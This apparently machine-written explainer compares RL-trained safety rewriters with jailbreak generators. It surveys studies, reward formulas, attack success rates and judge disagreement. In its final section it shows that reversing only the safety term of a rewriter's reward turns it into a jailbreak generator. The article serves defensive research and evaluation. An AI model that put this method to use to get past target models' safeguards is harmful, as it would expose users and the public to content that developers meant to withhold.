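# Learned Safety Rewriters and Learned Jailbreak Generators: How Far One Is the Other with the Reward Reversed

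## What are a safety rewriter and a jailbreak generator?

A safety rewriter is a language model that rewords what people send to another language model, called the target model, so that the target model gives a safe and still useful answer. A jailbreak generator also rewords requests to a target model, but to obtain an answer that the model's developers trained it to withhold.

Researchers build safety rewriters and jailbreak generators in much the same way. A fairly small model rewords an input, the target model answers it, and a judge (a classifier or another language model) scores the answer. The scores are used to train the rewording model, which over many rounds learns to produce wordings that score well. In the basic version, the target model never changes. The rewording model can be much smaller than the target. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt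 Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put rewriters with less than half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in front of a target with 70 billion.

Two requests show how the loops run: a cooking question, and a request for instructions for building a weapon.

The safety rewriter makes the cooking question a little clearer, the target model answers it, and the answer earns a high score if it is both safe and good. In *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a weighted sum of a quality score and a safety score, with fixed weights. They compute the quality score from the answer and the user's original question, not the reworded one, so a rewriter that changes the subject loses points. The weapons request is usually disguised, because the target model would probably refuse a plain one without the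 rewriter's help. Here the good outcome is a refusal. Kaneko and colleagues first teach their rewriter to recover the plain request from the disguised one, then reward it when the target model's reply is close to a standard refusal.

The jailbreak generator takes the plainly worded weapons request and rewrites it. Its reward is high if the target model's answer contains what the request asked for, and close to zero if the model refuses. The cooking question serves no real purpose in this loop, because a recipe contains no harm for a judge to detect, however the generator phrases the question. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that trains both an attacker and a defender, accordingly gives the attacker only harmful requests and adds harmless ones when training the defender. The two loops therefore differ in their inputs as well as their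 rewards.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and red teaming

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse requests in areas such as weapons, fraud or hacking. They also try to avoid over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that look like harmful ones. Software often detects refusals crudely. Kaneko and colleagues, for instance, treat a reply as a refusal during live operation if it contains any of 208 stock phrases.

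A jailbreak is an input worded so that a model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the term more formally in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In their definition, a single jailbreak is a transformation that turns a plainly worded harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′, and a jailbreaking method is any process that builds such transformations using a model to practise on, a set of prompts and a judge. The practice model may be the eventual target or a stand-in for it. Researchers call an attack that uses a stand-in a transfer attack.

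A jailbreak generator is a learned method of this kind. Without the word "harmful", the definition also fits a safety rewriter. A safety rewriter turns one prompt into another, and its developers build it from a practice model, a set of prompts and a judge.

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which red teaming is an organised search of an AI system for harmful abilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. In practice the term covers nearly any adversarial testing, by people or by software. The same jailbreak generator is a red-teaming tool when the target's developer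 runs it and an attack when somebody else does.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is a way to train a model when nobody can supply the right output but somebody can score the outputs it produces. This is the case for both safety rewriters and jailbreak generators. Kaneko and colleagues say they use the method because no one knows in advance which rewording best balances safety and usefulness, so the model has to search for it.

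The model in training is the policy. For any input it assigns a probability to every possible rewording, and running it means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The reward is the number that the rewording earns once the target model has answered and the judge has scored the answer. Training consists of drawing rewordings, collecting their rewards and adjusting the policy's parameters so that the rewordings with high rewards become more probable. The rule for the adjustment is the policy gradient, which Kaneko and colleagues write in essentially this form:

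∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(p′) ]

J is the average reward that training tries to raise, and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The term ∇ log π(p′) is the direction to move those parameters to make the rewording p′ more likely. R(y) is the reward for the target model's answer y, and it weights that term, so a rewording that earned 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that earned 0.1. E means an average over many draws.

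To apply the formula, the trainer needs the target model's answers and their scores, but not access to the model's internals. The method therefore works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only by sending text and reading the reply. This makes it useful both to companies that want to protect an application built on someone else's model and to attackers.

A policy trained only to maximise reward tends to find one wording that scores well and repeat it for everything, or to drift into text that no person would write. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier prompt optimiser, trained by reinforcement learning, that produced garbled prompts of little use with other models. The usual remedy is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the initial policy, measures how far the current probabilities have moved from the copy's, and subtracts a multiple of that distance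 from the reward. Wang and colleagues thus maximise the average of R − β·D, where R is the reward, D is the distance and β sets the weight of the penalty. A higher β keeps the rewordings more natural and varied but limits how much reward the policy can gain.

Two algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of outputs for the same input and scores each against the group's average.

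In GRPO, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four rewordings of one request earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so their scores are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first rewording more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two unchanged. If all four had earned the same reward, high or low, the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The same is true for an attacker when every attempt is flatly refused.

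### The judge and the attack success rate

Everything above depends on the judge, since the policy learns whatever the judge rewards. Some judges only look for refusal phrases. Others are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, or general language models given written instructions. A judge can give a verdict (safe or unsafe) or a graded score, and training works better with a graded score. Wang and colleagues use the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, and their safety reward is the probability it assigns to the word "safe" as against "unsafe". Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to score answers between 0 and 1 during training, then test the results with a different judge, which is sensible because the policy may have overfitted to the first.

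The standard measure of an attack or a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an unsafe answer. Attackers try to raise this rate, while defenders try to lower it. Interpreting it takes some care.

The success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, so more attempts raise it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that an attack with a 1 percent chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 percent of the time. They chose 392 because one published comparison drew that many answers per request for a new method but only one for its rival, then reported success rates of 89 percent for the new method and 31 percent for the rival. They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 prompts from another study without any jailbreak, drew fifty answers to each, and got at least one "success" for 83 percent of the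 prompts. Many of those prompts were not harmful on any reasonable reading, which also inflates the rate.

Judges also make mistakes, and these can skew comparisons between systems. If α is the true rate of unsafe answers, the measured rate will on average be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches times α, plus the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags times 1 − α. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80 percent of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge misses more unsafe answers than it wrongly flags safe ones on the first system and does the reverse on the second.

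*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect is in practice by running eight judges from published papers on identical answers. On the same 520 replies from Llama 3 8B, one judge reported a success rate of 1.9 percent and another 7.7 percent, while a human annotator put it at 5.0 percent. The annotator was one of the researchers, working alone, so that figure is only a reference point. The judges disagree partly because they define success differently. Some count any reply that does not refuse, while others count only replies that could plausibly do damage. Judges also make mistakes. The one that reported 7.7 percent flagged 34 replies that the annotator did not count, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. It saw the replies without the requests, and probably flagged the refusals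 because they mentioned weapons.

This is a nuisance when comparing two papers and a worse problem when training a model. A safety rewriter trained with that last judge would lose reward for some of the refusals it is supposed to bring about, and a jailbreak generator would gain reward for attacks that failed. Yet of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

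### From red teaming to rewriting

Jailbreak generators came before safety rewriters. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, after users had provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 people. Developers who wanted to find such failures before release paid people to look for them, which was slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), work done mainly at DeepMind, used a second language model instead. This model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be offensive. Before the questioner had any training for the task, 3.7 percent of its half a million questions drew offensive replies, 18,444 in all. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the classifier's estimate,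 and the share rose above 40 percent.

That figure came with the weakest KL penalty tested, under which the questioner relied on one tactic that worked, and 78 percent of its questions contained the same word. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and about as effective as those of paid human adversaries. The questioner used the same loop as a jailbreak generator, but it doesn't quite fit the definition used here because it made up its own questions instead of rewording a particular request.

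Perez and colleagues meant the method for defence. Their summary on DeepMind's website lists ways a developer can use the failures the method finds, such as deleting offensive passages from the training data or training the model away from its bad answers. They also saw that outsiders could use it to attack commercial models on a large scale. The developer has to stop every attack because an outsider needs only one to succeed, and inputs that break one model often break others. But the developer can test first, with no limit on queries and with knowledge of the training data. Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and its target jointly, so that the attacker kept finding failures and the target kept learning from them.

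By 2024 researchers had turned the loop to protection, placing the trained model between the user and the target. When Wang and colleagues introduced their rewriter, they noted that rewording can improve a model's answers and can also be used to attack it. The rewriter of Kaneko and colleagues, from 2025, keeps learning during an attack. In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues, who trace their attacker back to Perez and colleagues, trained an attacker and a defender in a single run. The attacker's reward is a judge's score, A, and the defender's reward on the same harmful requests is 1 − A. Their defender is the target model itself, not a rewriter placed in front of it, but the opposite rewards suggest that a rewriter might be trained the same way.

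A jailbreak generator may simply be a safety rewriter with its reward reversed. If so, publishing the code for a good rewriter also reveals most of what is needed to build a jailbreak generator, and a laboratory with a strong generator already has most of a defence. But a published rewriter might give an attacker little help if the two differ in deeper ways, such as in the requests they train on or in the requirement that the rewriter keep harmless answers useful. The rest of the evidence is needed to determine how exact the reversal is and what it means for the people who build, test and release these systems.

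## How is a safety rewriter trained, and how well does it protect?

A safety rewriter has to protect the target model without making its answers to harmless questions worse. Rewarding only refusals produces a rewriter that makes the target refuse everything, and there is no protection if only good answers are rewarded. Most of the design work goes into balancing the two goals, and researchers disagree about whether making the target safer has to make it less useful.

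### A small model that rewords everything

Wang and colleagues started with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and trained it in two stages. The first stage was supervised, meaning that the model learned from worked examples. Each example paired a user's original prompt with an improved version, and the pairs came from an earlier project that aimed at better answers, not safer ones. The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO, on a mixture of ordinary prompts and jailbreaks from two public collections. Each answer from the target model earned the reward

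R = λ · quality + (1 − λ) · safety

with λ set to one half. Llama Guard 2 supplied the safety term. The quality term came from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how much people will like an answer.

The two terms had equal weights but not equal influence, because the safety score cannot exceed 1 and the quality score can. On one set of ordinary questions, the rewriter raised the average quality score of the target Vicuna 7B's answers from 2.0 to 2.7. That gain of 0.7 is 70% of the maximum safety score, so the reward probably favoured better answers more than the weights suggest.

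To test protection, the researchers disguised 50 harmful requests with four published attack methods and sent them to two open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. The attack figures below are averages over the four methods. The win rate is the share of ordinary questions on which the model's answer beat one from a version of GPT-4. The win rates are all low because GPT-4 is hard for models of this size to beat.

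| Defence | Vicuna: attack success | Vicuna: win rate | Llama 2: attack success | Llama 2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 4.9% | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 36.0% | 1.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Ten paraphrases, combined | 40.0% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Rewriter, supervised stage only | 41.0% | 4.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Rewriter, both stages | 42.0% | 4.6% | 10.5% | 8.3% |

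The trained rewriter roughly halved the attacks' success rate and left ordinary answers about as good as before. Asking GPT-3.5 to paraphrase each prompt, with no training, protected slightly better but cut the win rate by more than half.

Paraphrasing protects partly by dropping what the prompt asked for. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the attack hides a harmful request inside a programming exercise. The paraphrasers returned a vague instruction to improve some code, with no code attached. Any answer to that is bound to be harmless, so the defence counts as successful, but such an answer would be useless to someone with a real programming question. The trained rewriter kept the code but dropped the line that stated the harmful purpose, so some of its protection may come from the same kind of loss.

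The researchers tried to correct for this with a score that credits each blocked attack in proportion to how closely the new prompt resembles the original. Averaged over all their targets, the rewriter scored only slightly higher than the single paraphrase, 0.72 to 0.69. Rewarding resemblance is also odd, since the original wording includes the attack's disguise.

On Vicuna, reinforcement learning added no protection beyond what the supervised stage had achieved. On Llama 2, it lowered the average attack success rate from 18.5 to 10.5 percent, nearly all of it through one attack, ReNeLLM, whose success rate fell from 38 to 8 percent. This drop is encouraging because the rewriter's training did not include ReNeLLM. But the same attack still succeeded 52 percent of the time on Vicuna, so the result did not carry over even to another model of the same size. Another attack succeeded more often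 on Llama 2 with the rewriter than without it, on 10 of the 50 requests instead of 6.

The rewriter also worked on commercial models it had not been trained with. The version trained on Llama 2 cut average attack success from 36.0 to 11.3 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 14.0 to 3.3 percent on GPT-4o, and it raised the win rate on both. However, the rewriter also made answers longer, by about 30 percent on Llama 2 and 55 percent on Vicuna. Automated judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the measured gain in quality may be due to length.

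Wang and colleagues also tried training the target model itself on the same data with the same rewards. This barely helped Vicuna, where attacks still succeeded 69.0 percent of the time, and it raised the rate for Llama 2 from 24.0 percent with no defence to 30.0 percent. Putting the rewriter in front of the newly trained models lowered the rates to 36.5 percent for Vicuna and 18.0 percent for Llama 2. With these rewards, training a separate small model was safer than training the large one.

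All of these attacks were prepared against the target without the rewriter and then replayed with it in place. The researchers report no test in which the attacker could query the protected system and adjust. The figures are best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because defences that withstand replayed attacks often fail against attackers who can adapt.

### Learning during the attack

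In many attack methods, the attacker sends a request, reads the refusal, changes the wording and tries again, sometimes dozens of times. Kaneko and colleagues designed their rewriter for these iterative attacks, and ran them with the rewriter already in front of the target.

Their supervised stage uses pairs of disguised and plain requests to teach the rewriter to recover the plain one. The same pairs could be reversed to teach a model to disguise requests. The rewriter only has to make clear what the user is asking for, because the target model's own training handles judging whether the request is harmful. The researchers expected this to help with harmless prompts too, since advice on writing good prompts also recommends being brief and clear. They therefore doubted the common view that a safer system must be less useful.

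Reinforcement learning follows, with separate rewards for harmless and harmful inputs. For a harmless input the reward is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

R = S(y, a) − max( [S(y, r) − S(a, r)] / [1 − S(a, r)], 0 )

Here y is the target model's answer, a is a good reference answer, and r is a standard refusal. S measures the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term rewards y for being similar to a. The second penalizes y only if it is more similar to r than a is.

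Suppose the reference answer and the refusal have a similarity of 0.4, as two unrelated English texts might. An answer with a similarity of 0.8 to the reference and 0.4 to the refusal gets a reward of 0.8, with no penalty. If the target refuses the harmless question outright, the first term is 0.4 and the penalty is 1, so the reward is −0.6. For harmful inputs, the formula swaps a and r, so a refusal gets 1 and full compliance gets −0.6.

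Unusually, the rewriter continues to train while the system is in use. Software checks each answer for stock refusal phrases. If it finds one, it treats the input as harmful and trains the rewriter on it, so that slight variations on the same request also end in refusal. In the main experiments, the rewriter was updated once every five inputs. A penalty keeps its parameters near their earlier values, and each update also replays some of the original training examples, both harmful and harmless.

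This design has two weaknesses. An attack that works on the first attempt triggers no update, because there is no refusal to detect. If the target wrongly refuses a harmless question, the software counts the question as harmful and trains the rewriter to cause more such refusals. The replayed harmless examples have to counteract this.

Another difficulty is that an iterative attacker sends nearly the same prompt over and over. Each update then pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction, and the rewriter becomes very good at handling one kind of prompt and worse at everything else. Kaneko and colleagues deal with this by keeping a running average of past gradients, which they call v. They split each new gradient g into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it, and shrink the parallel part:

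g′ = λ · g∥ + g⊥

In this formula λ is a damping factor, set to 0.01. If past updates all pointed along the first axis and the new gradient is (3, 4), the update is (0.03, 4). Shrinking the part of the gradient that follows past updates was the most important component of the method. Removing it raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points, while removing the replayed examples raised it by only 1.1 points.

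The target models were GPT-4o mini (labeled GPT-4 in the paper's tables), OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. For each test, the researchers left the attack out of the rewriter's training data, so the rewriter had not seen it before deployment. The strongest attack was LLMStinger, a jailbreak generator trained by reinforcement learning. Its success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, were as follows.

| Target model | No defence | Best earlier rewriting defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
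|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 54% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 90% | 66% | 57% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 68% | 62% | 36% |

A large share of the protection came from updating the rewriter during use. Without updates, it did slightly worse on both open models than an earlier defence, Defensive Prompt Patch, against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. With updates, it beat every earlier rewriting defence against every attack, and attack success rates fell to between 23 and 38 percent. The pattern mostly held in Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese. In German, for example, it failed for a gradient-based attack on OLMo 2, which succeeded 45 percent of the time against the fixed rewriter and 50 percent against the updating one.

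The test conditions probably favoured updating. The rewriter kept learning throughout the evaluation, which mixed about 2,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless tasks in random order. A real service would see a much smaller share of attacks, so the rewriter would have less to learn from.

On harmless tasks the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when the target model finds the correct answer more predictable. The rewriter with updates lowered it from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini and from 7.2 to 6.3 on OLMo 2. The drop on Llama 3, from 7.4 to 7.0, was not statistically significant. Two earlier defences raised perplexity to between 9.2 and 10.5 across the three models. The rewriter's results support the researchers' view that clearer prompts can serve both aims, although perplexity does not measure how often the system refuses harmless questions. The fixed rewriter did slightly better than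 the updated one on all three models.

Kaneko and colleagues admit that their method may not hold against new kinds of attack and cannot stop all the existing ones. They also warn that learning during use takes computing power that a real-time service may not have, though in their own tests, on eight high-end processors, it added only a few milliseconds to the average response time. A larger limit is that, in their results, a persistent attacker still gets an unsafe answer to 36 percent of harmful requests. That is far better than 99 percent, but too high for anyone to rely on the rewriter as the only defence.

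### Pictures, and other places to intervene

The same recipe works for text-to-image models. In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo clean up several thousand offensive image prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the 3,390 resulting pairs, then trained it further with PPO. The reward is 5 times the probability that the picture is acceptable, plus a score for how well the picture matches the text, minus a KL penalty.

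They capped the matching score at 0.31 because higher values made training unstable and weakened the protection. Safety therefore dominates this reward, the reverse of what seems to have happened with the 2024 text rewriter. The matching score compares the picture with the reworded prompt, not the user's original, so a rewriter could change the subject without lowering that score. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the rewriter close to the supervised model, discourages this.

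On 300 test prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion fell from 49 to 24 percent. It was 38 percent after the supervised stage alone, so reinforcement learning produced more than half of the drop. One of the classifiers behind these figures was also used in the training reward, which could have made the results look better than they were. But the share also fell by about half, from 25 to 13 percent, when measured with a classifier not used in training.

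The text rewriter of Kaneko and colleagues succeeds when it exposes a harmful request so that the target refuses it, whereas the image rewriter succeeds when it removes the offensive part so that the user still gets a picture. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts that the commercial generators DALL-E 3 and Midjourney both refused. After rewriting, DALL-E 3 accepted 18 of them and Midjourney 19. Judged by refusals alone, this would look like a very effective jailbreak, so the pictures must be checked for offensive content to tell whether it was one.

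With vision-language models, which answer questions about images, a harmless sentence and a harmless photograph can be dangerous together. *VLMGuard-R1* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about wanting to embrace a new world and attaches a photograph looking down from a rooftop. The paper's rewriter processes both and adds a suitable reminder to the text before it reaches the target model.

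The researchers put their effort into the training data. For each of about 10,000 examples, a larger model compared a safe answer with an unsafe one, traced the danger to the text, the image or the combination, and then wrote a safer prompt. The researchers judged this data good enough that supervised training would suffice without reinforcement learning. They did not test this judgement, because they compared the rewriter with other kinds of defence but not with a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning. It is plausible, though, because their pipeline supplies the target wordings that Kaneko and colleagues said nobody could write in advance.

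On a benchmark of such combined dangers, the rewriter raised the average safety score of five models by 43.6 percent. Helpfulness on the same benchmark rose from 45 to 58 percent for the weakest model, LLaVA 1.5, but fell from 63 to 51 percent for the largest, InternVL2.5-78B. A weak model seems to benefit from having the situation spelled out, while a strong one may mostly lose detail.

More recent work applies reinforcement learning to other parts of the system. *SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) leaves the user's message alone and changes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the target model. After the target answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores the answer for quality and safety. If the scores are too low, a trained agent picks one of eleven ways to revise the instructions, and the target tries again. The agent doesn't write the revision freely, so it has far less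 to learn than a rewriter does.

Its reward multiplies the two scores instead of adding them:

r = q⁶ · s⁴

where q is quality and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A perfectly written answer with a safety score of 0.5 would earn 0.75 under an equally weighted sum. Here it earns 0.06, and a further rule sets the reward to zero if any critical safety measure falls below a threshold. Good writing can no longer make up for an unsafe answer.

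Across four target models, this raised the average score, which is also the training reward, from 0.305 to 0.818. But always using the best of the eleven revisions, with no learned choice, reached 0.807 and beat the trained agent on two of the four models. Almost all of the benefit came from scoring the answer and trying again. In image generation, *SafeGuide* similarly uses reinforcement learning to decide when and how strongly to steer the generator away from unsafe content as the image forms, instead of working through the prompt.

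### Rewriting compared with filtering

The usual alternative to a rewriter is a filter, a classifier that blocks inputs that look harmful. Every false alarm from a filter turns away a user with a legitimate question. A rewriter passes every input on and leaves the decision to the target model, so when it misjudges a harmless question, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A rewriter can also improve ordinary answers, which a filter can't do, and it can keep the acceptable part of a request, as the image rewriter does.

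Kaneko and colleagues found that their rewriter protected the two open models only slightly better than two detectors, GradSafe and JBShield. With Llama Guard as judge, attacks succeeded more often against GradSafe than against the rewriter, by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points depending on the attack. The difference between JBShield and the rewriter was never more than 2.2 points, and JBShield did very slightly better on one attack. The case for rewriting is strongest for someone building on a commercial model, because both detectors need access to the target model's internal workings, which that person does not have.

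Filters are also improving. *RLShield* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to set a separate detection threshold for each input, whereas a conventional filter applies one threshold to all. It improves on earlier detectors by up to 7.3 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, and runs about three times as fast on average. A developer who controls the target model can also train it to recognize disguised requests on its own. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs plain harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to give both the same refusal. It uses the same kind of pairs as the supervised stage of Kaneko and colleagues, but the trained model doesn't need a second model to run alongside it.

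Rewriting delays every request, including the great majority that are harmless. The 2024 text rewriter added a modest delay, 6 to 7 percent of the time the target took to answer. That figure covers only the rewording, not the extra time the target spends writing longer answers. Systems that check an answer and try again, like that of Orme and colleagues, need another answer and another round of scoring for each attempt.

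The change in meaning is harder to measure and probably matters more. Wu and colleagues regard safety and faithfulness to the user's words as inherently in conflict, and their method lowered the match between pictures and the original prompts by an average of 12 percent when combined with other safeguards that steer the image generator. Kaneko and colleagues found no such conflict on average. The two results are compatible because a rewriter can expose what a prompt is asking for without losing any of its meaning, whereas cleaning up a prompt means removing part of what the user wrote.

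The training data also affect how much usefulness the target model loses. When Chen and colleagues left out the harmless examples, about a tenth of the total, their rewriter became slightly safer, but the target model's score on ordinary, harmless questions was 73 percent, compared with 94 percent when those examples were included. With no rewriter, the score was 93 percent.

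## Does changing the sign of the reward turn one into the other?

Changing the sign reverses the training exactly, but this helps an attacker only if the change is limited to the right part of the reward. Negating the whole reward of a typical safety rewriter produces a model that makes the target's answers worse in every respect, which is useless even to an attacker.

### The reversal in the update rule

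Training either model means raising the average reward of the target's answer y, which Kaneko and colleagues write as

J(θ) = E[ R(y) ]

Written out as a sum over rewordings p′, J is Σ π(p′) · R̄(p′). Here π(p′) is the probability that the policy writes p′, and R̄(p′) is the average reward of the target's answers to it. Only π depends on the parameters θ. The target and the judge stay fixed, so R̄ is just a number attached to each rewording, and the gradient acts on π alone. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the result is the policy gradient given earlier:

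∇J(θ) = Σ π(p′) · R̄(p′) · ∇ log π(p′) = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(p′) ]

The reward appears once, as a multiplier, so the gradient is linear in R. Replacing R with −R reverses the gradient's direction without changing its length. A step that would have made the target's answers safer now makes them less safe.

Judges usually score answers between 0 and 1, so in practice the opposite of a reward r is 1 − r, not −r. The added 1 makes no difference on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π(p′) is zero. But the constant does affect the update from a single draw. If a rewording earns 0.9, the rewriter's update makes it more likely with a weight of 0.9, and the reversed update also makes it more likely, with a weight of 0.1, so the two policies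 separate only over many draws.

GRPO makes the reversal exact for every group of draws, because it subtracts the group's mean μ from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. When every r becomes 1 − r, the mean becomes 1 − μ and the standard deviation stays the same, so the normalised score, called the advantage, is

[(1 − r) − (1 − μ)] / σ = −(r − μ) / σ

Suppose three rewordings of one request lead to answers with safety scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting the mean (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.33) gives advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the reward is instead 1 minus the safety score, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the advantages become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training therefore makes the rewriter more likely to produce the first rewording and the generator less likely to produce it.

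The advantages also don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would give the same three advantages, so an attacker's reward only has to decrease linearly as safety increases. *Bait* (2026) uses this dependence on direction to defend models trained on user-supplied rewards. The defence adds openly harmful answers to each group and treats the reward as harmful if it gives them a higher average score than the model's own answers.

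The two training runs make equal and opposite updates only on the first step. After that the policies differ, so they generate and learn from different rewordings. PPO and GRPO add a smaller asymmetry when they take several steps on the same batch, because they stop changing an output's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. With limits of 20 percent either way, a rewording that starts at a probability of 10 percent stops rising at 12 percent in one run, an increase by a factor of 1.2, and stops falling at 8 percent in the other, a decrease by a factor of 1.25. These limits have no effect on the first step of each batch.

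### The penalty that keeps its sign

With a KL penalty, the objective is E[R] − β·D, where D is the distance from the starting model. Training an attacker changes the sign of R but not of the penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study, trains an attacker and a defender together, gives each its own reward, and subtracts a KL penalty from both rewards. The penalty keeps both models close to readable text, which also makes good outputs easier to find.

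Reversing the penalty for moving away from the starting model would reward the policy for doing so, and the easiest way is to write nonsense. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a coding error reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language, so it learned to write fluent text of the kind that human raters had marked lowest.

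When every output either succeeds or fails, training with the penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of success by e^(1/β), provided it reaches its optimum. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) states this result for image generators, but the algebra is general. If each rewording always leads to a safe answer or always to an unsafe one, a safety rewriter therefore multiplies the odds of a safe answer by e^(1/β), and a generator trained with the reversed reward divides those odds by the same factor.

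When β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4. If a starting model's rewordings lead to safe answers 90 percent of the time, the odds of a safe answer are 9 to 1. The rewriter multiplies those odds by the factor, raising them to about 67 to 1, or 98.5 percent safe. The generator divides them by the same factor, lowering them to about 1.2 to 1, or 55 percent safe. The attack success rate falls by 8.5 percentage points with the rewriter and rises by 35 with the generator, because when most answers are already safe, the rate has more room to rise than to fall.

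The same result limits both policies. No rewording can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was in the starting model, and a rewording that the starting model would never produce still has a probability of zero. With β = 0.5, a wording that the starting model produces once in a million draws would appear at most about seven times in a million. The rewriter and the generator are two reweightings of what one model already produces. If that model almost never produces a disguised request, reversing the reward won't help an attacker much. The limit is looser when β is small, and according to the textbook, much recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty altogether.

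### Why negating the whole reward fails

Wang and colleagues' reward is a weighted sum of the quality and safety of the target's answer. In this example, the two terms have equal weights, and a harmful request is reworded in three ways. Rewording A leads to a clear, safe reply, B to a detailed, dangerous one, and C to a few garbled, abusive sentences that don't answer the request. The example's scores are invented.

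| Rewording | Quality | Safety | Rewriter's reward | Whole reward negated | Only safety reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

In the earlier example, the rewriter's rewards for A, B and C are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Negating the whole reward reverses the advantages, so A gets −1.22, B gets 0 and C gets +1.22. Training then favours C, whose answer is useless to anyone, while B, whose answer is the only one an attacker wants, provides no training signal.

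The last column keeps the quality term and replaces safety with 1 − safety. B now has a reward of 0.8 and the other two have 0.5 each, so B's advantage is +1.41 and A and C each have an advantage of −0.71.

Negating the quality term causes another problem, because Wang and colleagues score the answer against the user's original question. With the sign reversed, an irrelevant answer gets a higher reward than a relevant one, so a policy could raise its reward by dropping the harmful request.

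Multiplying the two scores, as Orme and colleagues do in their reward q⁶ · s⁴, doesn't solve the problem. The product is close to zero if either score is low, so B gets a reward of 0.0004 and C almost nothing, compared with 0.35 for A. Negating the reward penalises A heavily and hardly distinguishes B from C. Replacing s with 1 − s in the product again favours B, which gets 0.11 while the others get almost nothing.

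Negating the whole reward works better with Kaneko and colleagues' reward, which compares each answer with a standard refusal and a compliant reference answer. In the earlier example, refusing a harmful request earns 1 and full compliance earns −0.6. Garbled text with a similarity of 0.1 to both the refusal and the reference answer would earn 0.1. After negation, compliance earns 0.6, garbled text −0.1 and refusal −1, which is the order an attacker would choose. On harmless requests, the negated reward favours refusals.

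The two rewards behave differently because the opposite of a refusal in one is specifically the compliant answer, while "not good" in the other covers every kind of bad answer. The reward that uses compliant answers requires an existing one for each harmful request in the training data, so it is least useful to an attacker for questions that nobody has answered yet.

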